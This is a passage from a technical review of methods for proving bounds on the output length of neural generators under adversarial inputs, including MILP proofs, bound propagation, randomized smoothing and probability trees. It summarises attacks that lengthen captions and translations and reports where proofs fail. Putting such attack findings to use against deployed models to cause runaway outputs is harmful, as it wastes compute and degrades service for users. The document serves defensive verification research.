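The limit therefore holds for every δ below 0.2. For a limit of K tokens, the optimum is δ + 0.2 − 0.4K, so a limit of two tokens holds for every δ below 0.6. Proving the looser limit takes one more copy of the decoder.

This program needs no binary variables. The model has only one ordinary token, so there is no best one to find, and the state falls by the same amount whatever the model chooses. Adding a ReLU after each update wouldn't change this at δ = 0.3, because h₂ would lie between 0.5 and 1.1, and a ReLU leaves positive values unchanged.

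In a larger model, binary variables create a gap between the relaxed optimum and the true one. Suppose the true optimum is −0.05, but the solver runs out of time after proving only that it is at most 0.03. The limit holds because the true optimum is below zero, but the solver has to report the case as undecided because its bound is still above zero.

### Captions for handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Multi-MNIST, their dataset of 28-by-112-pixel pictures, each showing one to three handwritten digits side by side. The captioning model has an encoder with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and a recurrent decoder with ReLU units. The embeddings and the decoder's state each have only 32 dimensions. The model captioned 91.2% of the test pictures correctly and never produced more than three digits on the training pictures.

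They first attacked 100 pictures at six radii: 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Random search tried 10,000 altered versions of each picture, and gradient search took 10,000 steps. Neither method lengthened any caption at a radius of 0.01 or below. Gradient search lengthened captions at larger radii, particularly 0.5.

| Original caption | Caption after the attack | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 1 | 6, 1, 1 | 0.1 |
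| 0, 7, 4 | 0, 1, 4, 3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 5, 3 | 0.25 |

Across the six radii in the main test, Wang and colleagues found four-digit captions only at a radius of 0.5. These captions break the specification, but none grows very long as the attacked translations did.

For the proofs, they set the limit K to the true number of digits in each picture and gave SCIP, a general-purpose solver, 30 minutes per picture. They sort the pictures into three groups at each radius:

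| Radius | Proved | Broken by an attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | The solver proves the limit | No attack succeeds | – |
| Growing | The share falls | Attacks begin to succeed | Many pictures, because the solver runs out of time |
| Large | The solver can't cover the set in time | Attacks succeed | Pictures that neither method settles |

The paper charts the shares of proved, broken and undecided pictures without giving percentages, but describes the undecided share as large. The number of proved pictures is a lower bound on the number that meet the limit, and the total minus the broken ones is an upper bound. If 40 pictures out of 100 were proved, 25 broken and 35 undecided, between 40 and 75 would meet the limit.

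An attack succeeds if it makes a caption longer than the model's original caption, while a proof compares the caption's length with the true number of digits in the picture. If the model already gives two digits for a picture of one digit, the specification fails at every radius, including zero. If it gives one digit for a picture of two digits, an attack can add a digit without breaking the specification.

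The smallest radii are also less demanding than they seem. A radius of 0.001 or 0.005 is smaller than the gap between neighbouring grey levels, so the original is the only 8-bit picture in the perturbation set. If the attacker has to submit an 8-bit file, running the model once on the original would settle the question. At 0.01, each of the 3,136 pixels can move by one grey level, so a proof covers at least 2³¹³⁶ pictures, or about 10⁹⁴⁴, which is far more than anyone could test.

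### Why larger models are out of reach

Encoding the digit captioner's choice of tokens takes 44 binary variables, one for each of the 11 tokens (ten digits and EOS) at each of four steps. The decoder's ReLU units take up to about 128 more. The encoder probably takes the most, since its convolutional layers process the whole picture.

The German-English translator that Wang and colleagues attacked has an input vocabulary of 36,548 tokens, and its training limited outputs to 50 tokens. If its output vocabulary is the same size, the choice of tokens over 50 steps takes

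36,548 × 50 = 1,827,400 binary variables.

Finding the best ordinary token for the objective would take about as many binary variables again. To allow word replacements, the program could encode each input word in the same way as a chosen output token and limit the number of replacements with a linear constraint, but a ten-token sentence would then need another 365,480 binary variables. Wang and colleagues ran their solver only on images.

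The number of cases grows much faster than the number of variables. A caption that exceeds a three-digit limit can begin in 10,000 ways, because each of its first four tokens can be any of the ten digits. For the translator, there are about 10²²⁸ possible sequences of 50 ordinary tokens. A solver can rule out many cases with a single bound, so it doesn't have to examine them one by one. A token needs no binary variable if its highest possible logit is below another token's lowest, because it can then never have the highest logit. But the bounds tend to widen with every step, and wide bounds rule out few tokens.

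Better software can't remove this difficulty entirely. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) points out that exact verification is NP-complete even for a simple ReLU network.

### What the proof assumes

The encoding is exact only for greedy decoding. Under sampling, output length is random, so a proof has to bound the probability of exceeding the limit. Beam search is deterministic, but it compares sums of log-probabilities, which contain exponentials and logarithms that linear constraints can't express exactly.

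The network itself must also consist of linear operations and functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. The LSTM decoder in *Show and Tell* has curved gate functions and multiplies variables together, so the method doesn't apply to it directly and couldn't show whether the captioner was robust or the attack on it was too weak. A program can approximate curved functions with many straight pieces, but each piece adds computation, and the proof must also account for the approximation error.

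The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed model rounds its numbers. It can therefore miss a counterexample that exists in the rounded model, or produce one that disappears when the model runs. In the one-dimensional example with δ = 0.1, the optimum is −0.1, so small rounding errors don't matter. With δ = 0.1999, the optimum is −0.0001. A common 16-bit format can only represent numbers just above 1 in steps of about 0.001, so rounding could reverse the result.

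In a model with several ordinary tokens, rounding can undermine the proof even when the optimum is clearly negative, because it can change an early token and lead the output along a path the proof didn't cover. To allow for rounding, the proof would have to let the solver pick any token whose logit is within the rounding error of the highest.

The solver usually also rounds. Suppose it accepts 0.000001 as zero for a binary variable d, and the bound u on a ReLU is 50,000. The constraint a ≤ u · d then allows a to be 0.05 when it should be zero. Tight bounds reduce both this error and the running time.

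### Later work

No later study appears to have repeated the exact length proof or applied it to another text generator. Wang and colleagues planned to train models against their attacks and then verify them, but there seems to be no published result. Computers and solvers have improved since 2019, so a rerun of the digit experiment would probably leave fewer pictures undecided.

The closest later work concerns agents that act in an environment. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) encodes recurrent ReLU networks exactly over many time steps. An agent's action changes the environment and therefore what the agent observes next, much as a generated token affects the next decoding step.

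One earlier approach converts the recurrent network into a network without memory, which becomes unmanageably large as the number of steps increases. Hosseini and colleagues encode the recurrent network directly, so the number of variables grows only in proportion to the number of steps. They also use fast approximate bounds to fix some of the binary variables before the exact solver starts. Their method was faster than earlier ones in every test, by up to a factor of ten. However, doubling the number of binary variables can square the number of cases to check, so running time may still grow faster than the number of variables.

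Hosseini and colleagues also handle requirements without a fixed time limit. They prove that this problem is undecidable in general, but they can settle some cases. One method looks for a run that returns to an earlier state and can therefore repeat forever. In a text generator, such a run would prove that an output never ends. Another method looks for a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. They tested these methods on standard reinforcement-learning tasks, not on text.

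## Can such proofs reach larger models and longer outputs?

The exact method is slow because the solver may have to split the problem into a huge number of cases. Interval bound propagation avoids this by replacing each value the network computes with a range that must contain it, working layer by layer from the allowed inputs to the logits. Wang and colleagues used such ranges to set the constants in their program, but the ranges can also be enough to prove robustness on their own. If the bottom of one token's logit range is above the top of every other token's, no allowed input can change which token the model chooses.

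Interval arithmetic often gives ranges that are far too wide, because it doesn't track how quantities depend on each other. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then x − x is zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

In a recurrent network this error can compound. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, p and q, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and every step replaces them with

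p′ = 0.6(p + q) and q′ = 0.6(q − p).

The new p reaches its maximum of 0.12 only when the old p and q are both 0.1, which makes the new q zero. But the two new ranges, each from −0.12 to 0.12, also include the case where both numbers are 0.12. The ranges therefore widen by 20% at every step, although the state shrinks by about 15%. After 20 steps the ranges run from −3.8 to 3.8, while neither number can actually be further than 0.0053 from zero.

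Ranges also widen from layer to layer. Shi, Zhang and colleagues measured this in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), using small transformers that classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The table shows how far one word's embedding could move, on average over ten reviews, while the label provably stayed the same. The last column shows the distance to the nearest real word that changes the label, a limit no valid proof can exceed.

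| Layers | Interval ranges | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Shi and colleagues' linear bounds keep each quantity between two linear functions of the changed embeddings, so x − x comes out as zero. These bounds are much better than plain ranges but also weaken with depth, from 48% of the limit with one layer to 7% with three.

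### Proving that the whole output stays the same

One way to prove that the length can't change is to prove that no token can. Let y₁, …, yₙ be the greedy output for the original input, and let yₙ₊₁ be EOS. For each step t, compute a lower bound Lₜ and an upper bound Uₜ on every logit, letting the input be anything in S but fixing the preceding text at y₁, …, yₜ₋₁. The certificate requires that

Lₜ(yₜ) > Uₜ(z) for every other token z, at every step t from 1 to n + 1.

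At the first step there is no preceding text, so every allowed input produces y₁. At the second step the preceding text is therefore always y₁, so every allowed input produces y₂, and so on up to EOS. Every x′ in S therefore gives the same output, with ℓ(x′) = n, which proves that n is both the maximum and the minimum length.

Suppose that, for the translator that outputs "dogs bark", the allowed changes can move any logit by at most 0.02 at the first step, 0.05 at the second and 0.08 at the third.

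| Step | Token | Its lowest logit | Closest rival | Rival's highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dogs | 3.98 | bark | 1.02 |
| 2 | bark | 3.45 | and | 1.15 |
| 3 | EOS | 2.52 | and | 2.48 |

The condition holds at all three steps, so every allowed input gives "dogs bark". If the perturbation limit doubles and the ranges double with it, EOS can fall to 2.44 and "and" can rise to 2.56, so the proof fails at the third step. There may still be no longer output, because the two logits may rise and fall together. Bounding their difference directly can still prove the third step. If the difference never changes by more than 0.06, EOS stays at least 0.14 ahead.

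The proof only has to follow the original output, which is already known. In a transformer, the program can insert that whole output and compute the bounds for every step in one pass, so a longer output doesn't send the ranges through more layers. In a recurrent decoder, each output token adds another state update, and each update may widen the ranges.

Long outputs are still hard to certify because a single close choice at any step makes the proof fail. If each step independently has a 99% chance of a wide enough gap, the proof succeeds for 74% of 30-token outputs but only 5% of 300-token outputs. In the reasoning models that Yuan and colleagues tested, some choices were so close that rounding alone changed "know" to "have". No proof of this kind can cover such an output, even if its length hardly varies.

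### Proving only the length

A length specification allows tokens to change as long as the model outputs EOS within the limit. To prove that a model meets it, a program has to list every token that could have the highest logit at each step and follow each one separately, because each choice changes the logits at later steps. The output provably has at most K tokens before EOS if, on every branch, EOS provably has the highest logit at one of the first K + 1 steps.

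With the doubled ranges, the translator can either stop after "dogs bark" or continue with "and" at the third step. If EOS is certain to follow "dogs bark and", every output has two or three tokens, which proves K = 3 even though the whole-output certificate fails. In the earlier version of the example, the "and" branch looped until it reached the cap, so no useful maximum would hold if that branch were reachable.

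The number of branches can grow exponentially, to about a million after only 20 steps if two tokens remain possible at each. The program could merge branches by using one range for the embeddings of all the possible tokens, much as Wang and colleagues did, but this makes later ranges wider. (The program that Spieker and colleagues use also follows a tree of outputs, but its branches come from random sampling on a single fixed input.)

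*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) draws a similar distinction for an attacker who changes the training data instead of the input. "Stability" means that no generated token changes, while "validity" means only that the attacker can't move the output into a predefined harmful set. A maximum length would be a validity property whose harmful set contains all outputs longer than K tokens. In the stability proof, changing k training examples can't alter the choice of token if the most popular token leads the next by at least 2k + 1 votes.

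### Verifiers for classifiers

Most verifiers for sequence models are designed for classifiers, which read a sequence but output a single label. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) propagated linear bounds back through every time step of recurrent networks, including LSTMs. It was limited to classifiers because "it is not straightforward to define a mistake" in other tasks. A length specification defines a mistake for generators, but later verifiers still mostly handled classifiers.

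Du, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Cert-RNN*, used zonotopes, which write each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Quantities that depend on the same unknown stay linked. They tested digit images that they had cut into strips, changing one strip at a time:

| Strips read by the LSTM | Certified change per pixel | Average time, *Cert-RNN* | Average time, *POPQORN* |
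|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0187 | 3 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 2 | 0.0176 | 8 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 29 minutes | 9 hours |
| 7 | 0.0056 | 1.5 hours | 25 hours |

Verifying an LSTM that detects malicious web addresses character by character took almost seven days on average. A 2021 verifier by Ryou and colleagues also unrolls the sequence step by step, so it needs more computation for longer inputs.

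Shi and colleagues' transformer proofs covered sentences of up to 32 words with one changed word, or 16 words with two. The researchers left out pretrained models such as BERT because they were too hard to verify tightly. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021) adapted zonotopes to attention and certified changes that were, on average, 28 times as large as those certified by the previous best method. It also covered long texts in which an attacker can replace every word with a synonym. Attention remains the main obstacle because it multiplies uncertain quantities together. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) still say these products make verification extremely difficult.

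These transformer methods prove robustness to changes in word embeddings, which covers replaced words but not inserted or deleted ones. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) certifies robustness to combinations of edits such as synonym replacement and word duplication, but only for LSTMs and related models. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) extends this kind of proof to a one-layer transformer.

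### A proof that includes the end of the word

Shao and colleagues already certify whole outputs for models that read words in photographs. They prove that every character stays the same up to the end token, which also fixes the length of the word. Their method bounds each quantity with linear functions, so it can handle the curved gates that the exact method can't encode directly.

They tested three models on six sets of photographs. The first has an LSTM decoder that feeds each predicted character back into the next step. The second is a five-layer vision transformer that predicts all characters in parallel. The third, a CTC model, assigns a label or a blank to each slice of the picture, then merges repeated labels and removes blanks. The table shows the share of correctly read words that each proof covered, with the sets ordered from hardest to easiest.

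| Largest pixel change | LSTM decoder | Vision transformer | CTC model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 88–95% | 96–99% | 95–100% |
| 0.003 | 35–82% | 59–87% | 57–90% |
| 0.005 | 11–52% | 41–75% | 18–59% |
| 0.01 | – | 12–42% | – |

The proof took an average of 92 seconds per word for the LSTM decoder and 14 for the transformer. Longer words were harder to certify for the models with LSTMs, and their share of certified words fell sharply above nine characters. For the decoder that feeds characters back, certification was difficult from 11 characters on. The transformer's share fell less because a longer word doesn't add steps to the computation.

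Different sequences of labels can merge into the same word, so the program for the CTC proof lists the labels that could come top in each slice and tests every combination. It stops without a proof if any slice has more than three possible labels, but this limit still allows up to 3ᵀ combinations for T slices. In practice, the ranges usually widen so fast that the program stops immediately. This branching is an easy case because no label affects the logits of later slices.

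### Ranges over inputs of any length

A state-space model such as Mamba reads text with a memory of fixed size. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, ask when ranges stay useful however long the text is. In a Mamba-type layer, each number h in the memory follows

h ← a · h + u,

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the layer keeps and u is what it adds. Both depend on the last few tokens but not on the memory. If the range of a has centre a_c, radius a_r and top a_max, and h and u have centres h_c and u_c and radii h_r and u_r, the memory's new radius is

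a_max · h_r + a_r · |h_c| + u_r.

With a fixed at 0.9 and u between 0.09 and 0.11, the radius of h settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. If a can also vary from 0.88 to 0.92, the radius settles at (0.02 × 1 + 0.01)/(1 − 0.92) = 0.375. The range is wider but still doesn't keep growing as the text gets longer. Xie and Alanwar prove that, given the ranges of a and u, repeated updates of this kind add no error of their own.

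By contrast, some state-space models rotate pairs of numbers in their memory, like p and q in the earlier example, so the ranges can grow without limit while the memory itself shrinks. The ranges can also grow in gated cells such as LSTMs, where the gates depend on the memory, even as the true effect of a change fades.

The experiments used two-layer classifiers of film reviews, with up to 4,096 tokens of licence text before each review. Xie and Alanwar measure how pessimistic the ranges are by dividing the drop in margin that the ranges allow by the drop predicted from the model's sensitivity to tiny changes.

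| Network | Result with plain ranges |
|---|---|
| Mamba and two similar designs | 508 to 178,000 times too pessimistic, but hardly changing between 256 and 4,096 tokens |
| Rotating memory | About 10⁶⁵ times too pessimistic with no added text, and too large for the computer's number format from 1,024 tokens |
| LSTM and GRU | Certified change to one token down to 0.012% of its starting value within 16 tokens, and zero from 128 tokens |

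Better shapes solve part of the problem. A disk keeps its size when it rotates, so using one disk for each rotating pair reduced the pessimism to a factor of about 5,000 to 6,000 at every length. On gated cells, zonotopes worked at longer lengths. With the largest memory budget, they kept at least a tenth of the certified change on most reviews, up to 128 tokens for the GRU and 512 for the LSTM.

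The study also certifies reviews preceded by any number of copies of a given passage. On normally trained models, these certificates covered at most 0.5% of reviews, even for changes of 0.00000001. After training that penalised wide ranges and limited how long the memory could last, they covered 72.2% of reviews under synonym replacement for one Mamba-like design, which had 83.7% accuracy on unaltered reviews. For Mamba itself, nearly all the reviews certified without added text were also certified with it, but accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs. After a review and 4,096 further tokens, these models' memory held no detectable evidence of the review, which makes it easier to prove that distant text has no effect.

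Training on short texts can make a model seem safer than it is. In Mamba, everything a memory cell takes in is scaled down by a factor tied to 1 − a, so pushing a towards 1 only delays the growth of uncertainty. With a = 0.9999, a range reaches only 5% of its final width after 512 tokens but 99% after 50,000. A generator trained for provable length could have the same problem when its outputs are much longer than its training texts.

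Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, gives a simpler bound for a linear classifier with state x ← Ax + Bu. Let ‖A‖ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and define ‖B‖ likewise. If every input number can change by at most δ and ‖A‖ is below 1, the radius of the state's range never exceeds

δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖).

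With δ = 0.01 and ‖B‖ = 2, the bound rises from 0.2 to 2 as ‖A‖ goes from 0.9 to 0.99. Having ‖A‖ < 1 is sufficient but not necessary for the ranges to stay bounded, although Thapliyal describes ‖A‖ = 1 as an exact threshold. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.6) and (0, 0.5) has a norm of 1.1, and its ranges still stay bounded.

Both studies certify labels, and nobody appears to have tried a whole-output proof for a Mamba-type generator. In such a proof, the output tokens are fixed, so they add no new uncertainty to the first layer. The uncertainty from the changed input soon starts to shrink by a factor of a per token. If a = 0.9, 0.5% of it remains after 50 tokens. Deeper layers are more complicated because their inputs still vary.

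### Prompts that fix the next token

*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) studies a generator. Its input is a fixed string, followed by free text of a certain length and one fixed final token. The string "overwhelms" the model if the next token is the same for every possible free text, so the perturbation set is all such texts.

The proof uses an upper bound, W, on how far any logit can move between two allowed inputs, and the gap between the top two logits on any one allowed input. If W is less than half the gap, the top token can't change. With a gap of 1.0 and W = 0.4, the top logit can fall by at most 0.4 and its rival can rise by at most 0.4, which leaves the top token at least 0.2 ahead.

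The program bounds W by calculating the most attention the last token can give to the free text. Suppose each of 300 fixed tokens has an attention weight of at least 1 before normalisation, and each of 30 free tokens has at most 2. The free text then gets at most 60/360, or 17%, of the attention. Doubling the length of the fixed string reduces this limit to 9%, so longer fixed strings are more likely to overwhelm the model.

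The experiments used a one-layer transformer trained on news articles and allowed only reorderings of one free text, either a line from *Hamlet* or a sentence from *The Old Man and the Sea*. Allowing only reorderings tightens the bounds because the model's normalisation depends on averages that reordering doesn't change. The *Hamlet* line still has more than 10²⁴ possible orders. The fixed strings had up to 500 tokens and consisted of random tokens, news sentences or the repeated phrase "what is it". W barely changed below about 180 tokens, then dropped sharply there and again at around 350. The program proved that some of the longer strings were overwhelming.

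Stambler and colleagues then let the model continue, adding each new token to the fixed text and repeating the proof. With the *Hamlet* line and a random or repetitive fixed string, the proof kept working as the model generated more tokens. With the longer free text and news sentences, W rose after a few tokens and the proof failed. This procedure applies the whole-output certificate one token at a time, but the experiments didn't continue to EOS. If none of the certified tokens is EOS, the proof establishes a minimum output length for all the reorderings, but no maximum.

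The method extends to deeper transformers in principle, but Stambler and colleagues say that the bounds become too loose to be useful.

### Has anyone certified a transformer's output length?

| Work | Network | What the proof keeps fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues; Du and colleagues (*Cert-RNN*) | Recurrent | Class label |
| Shi and colleagues; *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* | Transformer | Class label |
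| Xie and Alanwar; Thapliyal | State-space | Class label |
| Shao and colleagues | LSTM decoder | Whole word, including its end |
| Shao and colleagues | Vision transformer, parallel output | Whole word, including its end |
| Stambler and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Next token, sometimes several |

No published work appears to certify a maximum output length for a transformer that generates text token by token, over a set of changed inputs. The vision transformer comes closest, since its certificates fix the length of each word, but it doesn't take its own output as input. It has about 700,000 parameters, one ten-thousandth as many as the 7-billion-parameter models that attackers have caused to produce overlong outputs.

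## What length guarantees can be given as probabilities?

A guarantee that allows a small chance of failure is often easier to get than a proof that allows none. The randomness can come from the model, which can produce different lengths for the same input if it samples its tokens, or from noise that someone checking the model adds to the input to see how much the length varies. Only added noise gives a guarantee against an attacker who can choose from a set of inputs too large to check one by one, and that guarantee applies only to the model combined with the noise.

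| Method | Source of chance | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated testing | Sampled outputs, and often randomly drawn inputs | Inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs |
| Adding up output probabilities | Sampled outputs | One prompt |
| Smoothing | Noise added to the input | Every input within a certain distance |

### Repeated testing

Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times, independently, and no output exceeds K tokens. If the true rate of overlong outputs is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is below 5% for any p above 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. After n clean runs, the bound at confidence 1 − α is

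p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. If one of the 300 outputs is too long, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to bound how often a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt. This version splits the 5% between an upper and a lower bound, so 300 clean runs give an upper bound of 1.2%.

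If every run uses the same prompt, the bound holds only for that prompt. If each run draws a new input at random, the bound holds for the average over such inputs. An attacker, however, chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one that produces a long output. In Wang and colleagues' random search at δ = 0.3, 79 translations in a million exceeded 100 tokens. At that rate, a 300-run test would have about a 98% chance of producing no translation that long.

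If an attacker can choose only from a small set of inputs, a tester can account for the attack by testing every one. For example, if the attacker can replace at most one token in a ten-token sentence, and the vocabulary has 36,548 tokens, there are 365,471 possible inputs, including the original. To show with 95% confidence that every input has at most a 1% chance of breaking the length limit, the tester needs about 1,570 runs per input, all within the limit, or about 575 million runs in total.

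### Adding up the probabilities

A program that can read a model's token probabilities can calculate bounds without sampling. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's reply to a prompt meets a given condition. Its program builds a tree of partial replies. At each step, it takes the most probable unfinished branch and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. It checks whether each completed reply meets the condition. The total probability of the replies that do is a lower bound, and adding the probability of all unfinished branches gives an upper bound.

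The condition can be "at most K tokens". Take the invented translator that outputs "dogs bark", with full sampling and K = 2:

| Runs of the model | Branch extended | Within the limit | Over the limit | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | 0.2% | 0% | 99.8% |
| 2 | dogs | 6.5% | 0% | 93.5% |
| 3 | dogs bark | 44.5% | 38.4% | 17.1% |

After three runs, the probability that the output has at most two tokens lies between 44.5% and 61.6%. These bounds are certain, unlike those from testing. A maximum length is a safety property, so the program can also reject a branch as soon as it reaches a third token. Wadhwa and colleagues use this shortcut for other safety properties.

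To save memory, their program drops improbable tokens, as Spieker and colleagues' does, but it adds the dropped tokens' probability to the upper bound, so the bounds remain valid.

The experiments covered leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, not length. They used five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, 300 prompts per task, and replies of at most 16 or 32 tokens. A prompt counted as risky if the program proved that the model met the condition less than 90% of the time. For toxicity, the program proved that the prompt was risky in 969 of 1,500 combinations of model and prompt, 7.6 times as many as a comparison method with the same budget. It left 313 combinations undecided for toxicity and 694, almost half, for insecure code. Each prompt took about two minutes.

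The comparison method adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct replies it draws, which makes it much slower than an ordinary statistical test. If a model met the condition 90% of the time, two failures in two runs would happen only 1% of the time. An ordinary test can therefore need only two runs to call a prompt risky with 99% confidence, so the tree's advantage is that its result is certain, not that it is faster.

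Long outputs are a serious problem for this method. If no token ever has a probability above 80%, any 100-token output has a probability of at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Accounting for half of the total probability at that length would take more than 2 billion branches. Loops are an exception. If each token in a loop has a probability of 99.99%, a single branch of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 90%, so the program could quickly prove that a prompt is likely to produce an overlong output.

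Nazeri and colleagues also search a tree, using the model's hidden states to steer the search towards harmful replies. Their method gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm, so if applied to length, it could prove that the risk of a long output is too high, but not that it is low.

The bounds in *BEAVER* each cover one prompt, with output sampled at a temperature of 1. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random from a collection of adversarial instructions and count those that make a model more than 10% likely to leak an address. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the collection's prompts do so for each model. Although the prompts are hostile, this result again applies to random draws, and an attacker who searches for the worst prompt could find one more effective than any in the collection.

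Checking every prompt in a set would give a worst-case guarantee. The program processed 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, running 32 at once. At that speed, checking the 365,471 sentences with at most one replaced token would take about three weeks, although the program might leave many of them undecided. With three replacements, checking every sentence would take almost a billion years.

### Adding noise to a picture

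Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for all inputs within a certain distance without checking each one. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make many copies of a picture and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. They run a classifier on the copies, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. A small change to the picture barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much.

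A text generator can be treated as a classifier that labels each input by whether the output has at most K tokens. Let p be the probability that the output for a noisy copy of the original picture meets this limit. The attacker then changes the picture by a Euclidean distance r.

Cohen and colleagues show which model would be worst. It passes every picture on one side of a flat boundary and fails every picture on the other side, and the attacker moves straight towards the boundary. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the model to pass with probability p, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original picture. After the attack, the distance is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r. So for any model at all,

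probability of passing after the attack ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

This is above one half, so that "at most K tokens" still wins the vote, whenever

r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. The tester doesn't know p, but can bound it from below by running noisy copies. The table uses 95% confidence and assumes that every copy passes.

| Noisy copies | p is at least | Certified radius | Chance of exceeding K after a change of size σ |
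|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.0% | 1.89σ | At most 18.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.75σ | At most 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 3.43σ | At most 0.75% |

The last column applies even to a system that adds noise once and generates once, with no vote. The theorem also holds if the model samples its tokens, but p then includes the randomness from both the noise and the sampling.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, come closest to using this method for length. They add noise to the picture, leave the text unchanged, and have another model sort the answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. They have to correct for any mistakes that model makes, but counting tokens needs no such correction. They also report that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual suffice with minimal loss, but in the table, which shows the best case for the model,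 going from 10,000 samples to 100 shrinks the radius by almost half.

These radii are small compared with the changes that image attacks use. In a 224-by-224 colour picture with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 moves the picture a distance of about 12.2. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies that all pass, the certified radius is 1.7. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per value would take a σ of about 3.5, several times the difference between black and white.

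Noise also makes models less accurate. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers were right 67% of the time with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. With σ = 1, they were provably right within a distance of 3 for only 12% of photographs.

### Length as a number

The label requires choosing K in advance. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, instead smooth a number by taking its median over the noisy copies. They used this to certify the positions of boxes around objects in photographs, but their theorem holds for any number computed from the input, including output length.

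Let K be the 84th percentile of the output length under noise around the original picture. Then about 84.1% of noisy copies give at most K tokens, and Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1. If the attacker moves the picture by σ, the bound in the previous derivation becomes Φ(1 − 1) = 0.5. At least half of the noisy copies of the attacked picture therefore still give at most K tokens, so their median output length is at most K.

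For a change of size r, the upper percentile is Φ(r/σ), and the lower one is Φ(−r/σ). Here are some invented lengths for a captioner with a cap of 512 tokens:

| Size of change | Percentiles measured without an attack | Median length under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50th | 12 |
| σ | 16th and 84th | 10 to 15 |
| 2σ | 2.3rd and 97.7th | 6 to 40 |
| 3σ | 0.13th and 99.87th | 0 to 512 |

The same noisy runs therefore give both a maximum and a minimum length. The minimum could in principle protect a speech recogniser against muting. But an attacker who replaces 0.64 seconds of silence with a sound like those Raina and colleagues used changes the input by up to 2.0 in Euclidean distance. Even if the recogniser were muted on none of 10,000 noisy copies, protecting the vote against this change would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.59 of full amplitude, which would drown out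 the speech.

The tester has to estimate the percentiles, so the bound needs a safety margin. With 2,000 noisy copies and 95% confidence, the upper bound for a change of size σ is roughly the 1,710th shortest output rather than the 1,683rd. For a change of 3σ, 2,000 copies are too few to give a bound below the cap, because even the longest output might be below the 99.87th percentile.

The median output length can be short even when the average computation is high. If 40% of noisy copies run to a cap of 8,000 tokens, the median can be 12 while the average is above 3,200. Chiang and colleagues also bound the average, but their bound depends on the largest possible value. If the average is 200 tokens under noise and the cap is 8,000, a change of size σ could raise the average to at most about 1,350. This bound is much weaker than the median bound in the table, but it limits the computation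 an attacker can cause.

No published study appears to have certified output length with either kind of smoothing. In object detection, the median method reduced the detector's average precision from 48.7% to about 32%, and only about 4% was certified. An attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1%, so the true robustness may be much higher than the certified level.

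### Deleting words at random

For text, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, delete words instead of adding normal noise. Their program removes each word with probability q, classifies what is left, and repeats this many times. An attacker who replaces r words changes nothing if the program happens to delete all r of them, which has probability qʳ. If the original text passes with probability p, the changed text therefore passes with probability at least

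p − (1 − qʳ).

This stays above one half if qʳ > 1.5 − p. The same condition covers any mix of r insertions, deletions and replacements. It covers insertions because deletion noise can also remove the inserted words.

With 4,000 clean samples, the certificate covers 3 edits at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%. More samples wouldn't increase these numbers, which are the same even for p = 1, so covering more edits requires a higher deletion rate.

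Huang and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had trained on texts with missing words:

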